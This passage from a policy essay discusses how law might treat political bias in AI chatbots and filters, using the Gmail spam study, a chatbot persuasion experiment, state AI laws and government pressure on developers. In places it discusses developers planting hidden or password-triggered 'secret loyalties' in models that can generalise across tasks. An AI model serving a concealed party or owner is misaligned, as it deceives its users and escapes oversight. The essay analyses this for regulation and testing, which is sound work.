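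The rule in *Griggs* lets an employer defend a disparity by showing that the practice is necessary to the business. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a smaller disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. The same rule would let a developer keep a misinformation filter that flags one party more often, provided it worked and no equally good filter had a smaller gap. Developer C would violate the rule by refusing a repair that narrows the gap without making the filter worse, and no one would have to prove his intent.

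Neither case protects political parties, and neither does Title VII. State AI laws have mostly followed the same categories. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, follows *Davis*. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Its protected classes include race, sex and religion, but not political party. The state attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose and training data, and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation. A company that discovers its own violation through testing has a defence.

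Colorado's original AI law focused on effects. It banned "algorithmic discrimination", meaning outputs that could lead to decisions about jobs, loans or healthcare that disfavour people because of race, religion or sex. Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* reports that xAI sued, with the support of the U.S. Department of Justice, and that the legislature has since repealed the ban. The FTC argues that even the revised law could push developers to alter accurate answers, because it may hold them liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products.

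A developer could break an intent rule by complying with an effects rule. If a model's answers disadvantage one group, the effects rule requires the developer to adjust the model, but that adjustment counts as deliberate steering under the intent rule. Meta was in a similar position when it deliberately changed Llama's answers to correct a political lean.

### Gmail's spam filter

A dispute over email spam filters shows how a law based on purpose applies to a large partisan gap in effects. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022), Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University created 102 email accounts and signed them up for messages from presidential, Senate and House candidates. Over five months, the accounts received more than 300,000 campaign emails. Gmail sent Republican emails to spam at a rate about 59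 percentage points higher than Democratic emails. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam, by about 20 and 14 points respectively.

The researchers wrote that they had no reason to believe the companies had created these biases deliberately. They also found that Gmail adapted when users opened messages or moved them out of the spam folder, so the gap reflected what a fairly passive user would see. The gap might also be partly due to how each party's campaigns wrote and sent their emails.

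In April 2022, Republican Party committees complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Google had made an illegal corporate contribution to Democrats because Gmail delivered Democratic fundraising emails and sent Republican ones to spam. Federal law defines a contribution as something of value given "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023, finding that Google had credibly shown its spam filter served commercial rather than electoral purposes.

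The FEC could reach that result even if every figure in the study was correct. Its reasoning is sensible for a filter that protects people from junk mail, because otherwise any business decision that happened to help a candidate could become an illegal donation. But it also meant that nobody had to decide whether the gap was justified, or whether Google could have closed it. (Google did offer campaigns of all parties a trial programme that exempted their emails from the usual spam detection. It helped both sides' messages get through, at the price of more unwanted mail.)

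In August 2025 the FTC raised the issue again, under a law that does not require an electoral purpose. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned Google's parent company that partisan spam filtering might violate the law on unfair or deceptive practices. His warning still began with the filter's effect, but the legal question was now what Gmail's users expected of the filter.

### Why effects might be enough

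A slanted answer can change a reader's mind regardless of what its author intended. Jillian Fisher and colleagues demonstrated this in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to use a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. They created the slants with hidden instructions, such as telling the model to answer as a radical Republican.

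In one task, people rated their agreement with statements on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, before and after discussing the subject with the chatbot. In the other task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise the budget after talking to the chatbot. They exchanged about five messages on average. People generally moved towards the chatbot's side in both tasks, including those in the other party. Those who said they knew more about AI moved less.

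The participants reacted to the answers and did not know the designers' purposes, so an accidental slant of the same strength should have had the same influence. The experiment is less informative about slants as weak as those in most commercial chatbots. Instructing a chatbot to be a radical produces a much stronger slant than ChatGPT's memory feature does, and people change their minds more easily about covenant marriage than about a candidate they have supported for years. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards. Even so, millions of people use the same few chatbots, and a small influence on each person could matter in a close election.

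The other argument for an effects rule is that a partisan gap is much easier to prove than an intention. A rule about intent would most easily catch developers who are careless about what they write down. It may also discourage testing, because a developer that measures a policy's political effect and then keeps the policy has created evidence against itself, while one that never tests can say it didn't know. Texas reduces this problem by giving companies credit for violations they find themselves.

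An intent rule still lets effects influence the decision. If officials are as ready as the participants in Knobe's experiment to call harmful side effects intentional, a rule that appears to require proof of purpose could in practice punish whichever slants the people in power dislike.

### Why intent still matters

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished two ways a state might be neutral between its citizens' moral and religious outlooks. It has neutrality of aim if it doesn't design its institutions to favour any of them. It has neutrality of effect if its institutions leave all of them equally strong. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impracticable, because any set of laws and schools will lead some ways of life to gain followers and others to lose them. Religious freedom, for example, weakens a faith that survives only by forcing people to stay.

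Rawls was writing about states, which have more power over people's lives than a chatbot's developer does. The argument still applies, because a developer can't avoid choosing which facts come first in an answer or when to say that experts agree. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), by Fisher and a different group of colleagues, similarly argues that training data, design and users' expectations all prevent complete neutrality, and that it isn't always desirable. The paper proposes eight ways to approximate it, including refusing some questions, presenting several reasonable views, disclosing a model's bias and giving people many different models to choose from.

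Neutrality can come in degrees, as Fisher and colleagues stress, so the impossibility of perfect neutrality doesn't excuse a large and avoidable slant. The greater trouble for an effects rule is choosing what to equalise. In the earlier example of a misinformation filter, 10% of one party's accounts broke the rule and 3% of the other's did, and the filter flagged 10.8% and 4.6% of them. Suppose a regulator ordered the company to flag 4.6% of both. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 2%, the company would have to cut its hit rate for the first party from 90% to about 28%:

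0.10 × hit rate + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.0464, so hit rate = 0.284

The filter would then miss about 72 of every 100 rule-breaking accounts in that party and 10 of every 100 in the other. It would flag each party's supporters equally often only by treating the same conduct very differently. A developer who did this would also be deliberately adopting a party-conscious policy.

Culpability also differs. A company that plants a loyalty in its AI has abused its users' trust, whereas Amazon made a mistake it could correct with one line. Deliberate acts deserve heavier penalties for the same reason the law distinguishes arson from a kitchen fire. Such penalties can also deter, since a threat works best on people who know they are breaking the rule.

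Intent also matters because a planted loyalty may spread to tasks nobody has tested. A model built to help a party could favour it when summarising a budget, screening job applicants or scheduling a campaign visit. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden aim supports the idea that such an aim can generalise. Alexa's gap could not spread, because it was a single missing refusal.

The contrast is not always so clear, because an incidental lean from training can affect many subjects, as the tests of reward models showed, and someone may plant a loyalty that operates only when a user enters a particular password. Future behaviour depends on whether the model itself has learned to pursue someone's interests. The developer's intention is evidence of that, but a regulator would have to examine the model too.

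### Duties to test, disclose and correct

A rule can require developers to look for slants and act on them without first deciding why they arose. The Energy Department's clause, for example, requires a contractor to test for systematic political bias, using matched pairs where feasible, and to repeat its checks every year unless the government sets another schedule. The contractor must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality. If the government identifies a material bias, the contractor must propose and carry out a repair at its own expense. The government can withhold payment or end the contract if the contractor doesn't correct a breach in the time allowed.

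Testing for effects would have worked well in the Alexa case. Swapping the candidates' names would have revealed the missing refusal in August 2024, before anyone made a video of it. Gemini is a harder case, because a test for party bias would not include requests for images of Vikings. A general accuracy test would have caught the inaccurate images, and outsiders would have known what to test if they had been told about the diversity policy.

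The duties would also create some of the evidence about intent that outsiders now lack. A company that knew about a slant and turned down an easy fix would have to give a reason, which investigators could check against its other decisions.

The weakness of rules based on effect is that vendors do much of the testing. Hickok objects that M-26-04 relies on companies' own evaluations, and that users' complaints go to the vendor instead of the government or the public. She also notes that the model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". A vendor can choose questions on which its model does well, just as Gemini's testers looked mainly for one kind of offensive picture. Independent testers with questions the vendor hasn't seen would help, but they would still miss many narrow loyalties if they could only question the model. A contract for sensitive work would therefore need to give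 them access to training data.

Disclosure also has limits. Users can learn about one instruction from a system prompt, but not about the preferences a model absorbed in training. Many people will never read the prompt, and a warning that appears often enough to be noticed may be too vague to help.

The duty to correct requires someone to decide what counts as biased. As with Meta's changes to Llama, this is easier for refusals than for the content of answers, because an official who orders a change to content is deciding where the political centre lies. These duties would work best if a measured effect triggered an explanation and a repair, and penalties were reserved for deception, concealment or deliberate favouritism. Even then, the government judging the repair might prefer its own slant.

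### When the government is the principal

A government can become a chatbot's principal, the party it acts for, without working on the chatbot itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that many U.S. executive branch decisions affect AI companies. The Commerce Department grants export licences for chips, the Justice Department and the FTC enforce antitrust law, and agencies buy the companies' products. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Companies that depend on such decisions learn to anticipate what officials want, so a chatbot can end up slanted without any official asking for it.

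Suppose a developer secretly softens its chatbot's criticism of the president to try to win a government contract. This meets the earlier definition of a secret loyalty, because the developer is deliberately serving a specific actor without telling users, even if the White House never hears of it. Like the company that trains a chatbot to please its owner, the developer cares about approval, and it would change the slant if another party took office.

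Republicans in Congress made a version of this accusation against the Biden administration. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which argued that the administration had tried to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the administration about AI. Republicans could point to public encouragement from the administration. Seven leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and Biden's executive order on AI that October made equity one of its aims.

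That record doesn't show that the White House caused Gemini's pictures. OpenAI began diversifying DALL·E 2's images a year before those promises. The accusation is more plausible as a claim about incentives, because a company that expected officials to care about discrimination had reason to worry more about discriminatory errors than about the opposite kind.

A better-documented example comes from social media. During the pandemic, Biden administration officials pressed platforms to remove posts they considered misinformation, and some publicly raised the possibility of antitrust action. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed them without deciding that question, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had standing to sue.

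The Trump administration's rules create the same kind of incentive in the other direction. In February 2026 Ferguson warned Apple that favouring or suppressing news articles because of their viewpoint might violate the FTC Act, after reports that Apple News preferred left-wing sources. In December Apple included Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster, among the many news organisations whose reporting will inform Siri's answers. Meta had added Newsmax in July. The New Republic suspects that both companies were trying to avoid accusations of bias.

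That is possible, but neither company has said so, and the lists also include outlets such as CNN and USA Today. Meta signed Fox News and the Daily Caller in December 2025, before Ferguson wrote to Apple, so his letter can't explain those deals. A desire for a politically varied audience could explain them. The Brookings finding that most chatbots changed little as power shifted in Washington also suggests that companies have not simply followed each administration, although it doesn't cover these later agreements.

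The Foundation for American Innovation proposes that Congress assign testing for hidden loyalties in AI systems to a body outside the executive branch, such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. The agencies now best placed to do this testing answer to a president who might benefit from a hidden loyalty. Moving the tests would reduce that conflict of interest, and publishing the results would let others check them. The testing would still be subject to politics, because a party also controls each chamber of Congress.

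In the December 2026 speech in which he accused AI developers of embedding their worldview in their models, Vice President Vance also called for legislation of a different kind. Speaking at Samford University in Alabama, he said that unless Congress passed protections for free speech in the age of "S.I.", the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. (S.I., for superintelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

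The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* contrasted Vance's address with his speech in Paris in February 2025, when he argued against excessive regulation of AI. Another writer at the magazine objected that he had exempted Musk, whose company has openly changed its chatbot's politics. Both replies are fair as criticism of Vance, but they don't show that a law is unnecessary. The address leaves unclear what such a law would forbid. Developers could embed a worldview on purpose or fail to notice that their choices reflect one, and a ban on intentional slants would cover only the first case.

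A law against both deliberate bias and unintended partisan effects would face a constitutional obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance. A chatbot's answers might not count as its developer's speech in the same way. If they don't, Congress would have more freedom to act. But the executive branch would probably enforce the law, so the Democratic president whom Vance fears would help decide which answers were biased.
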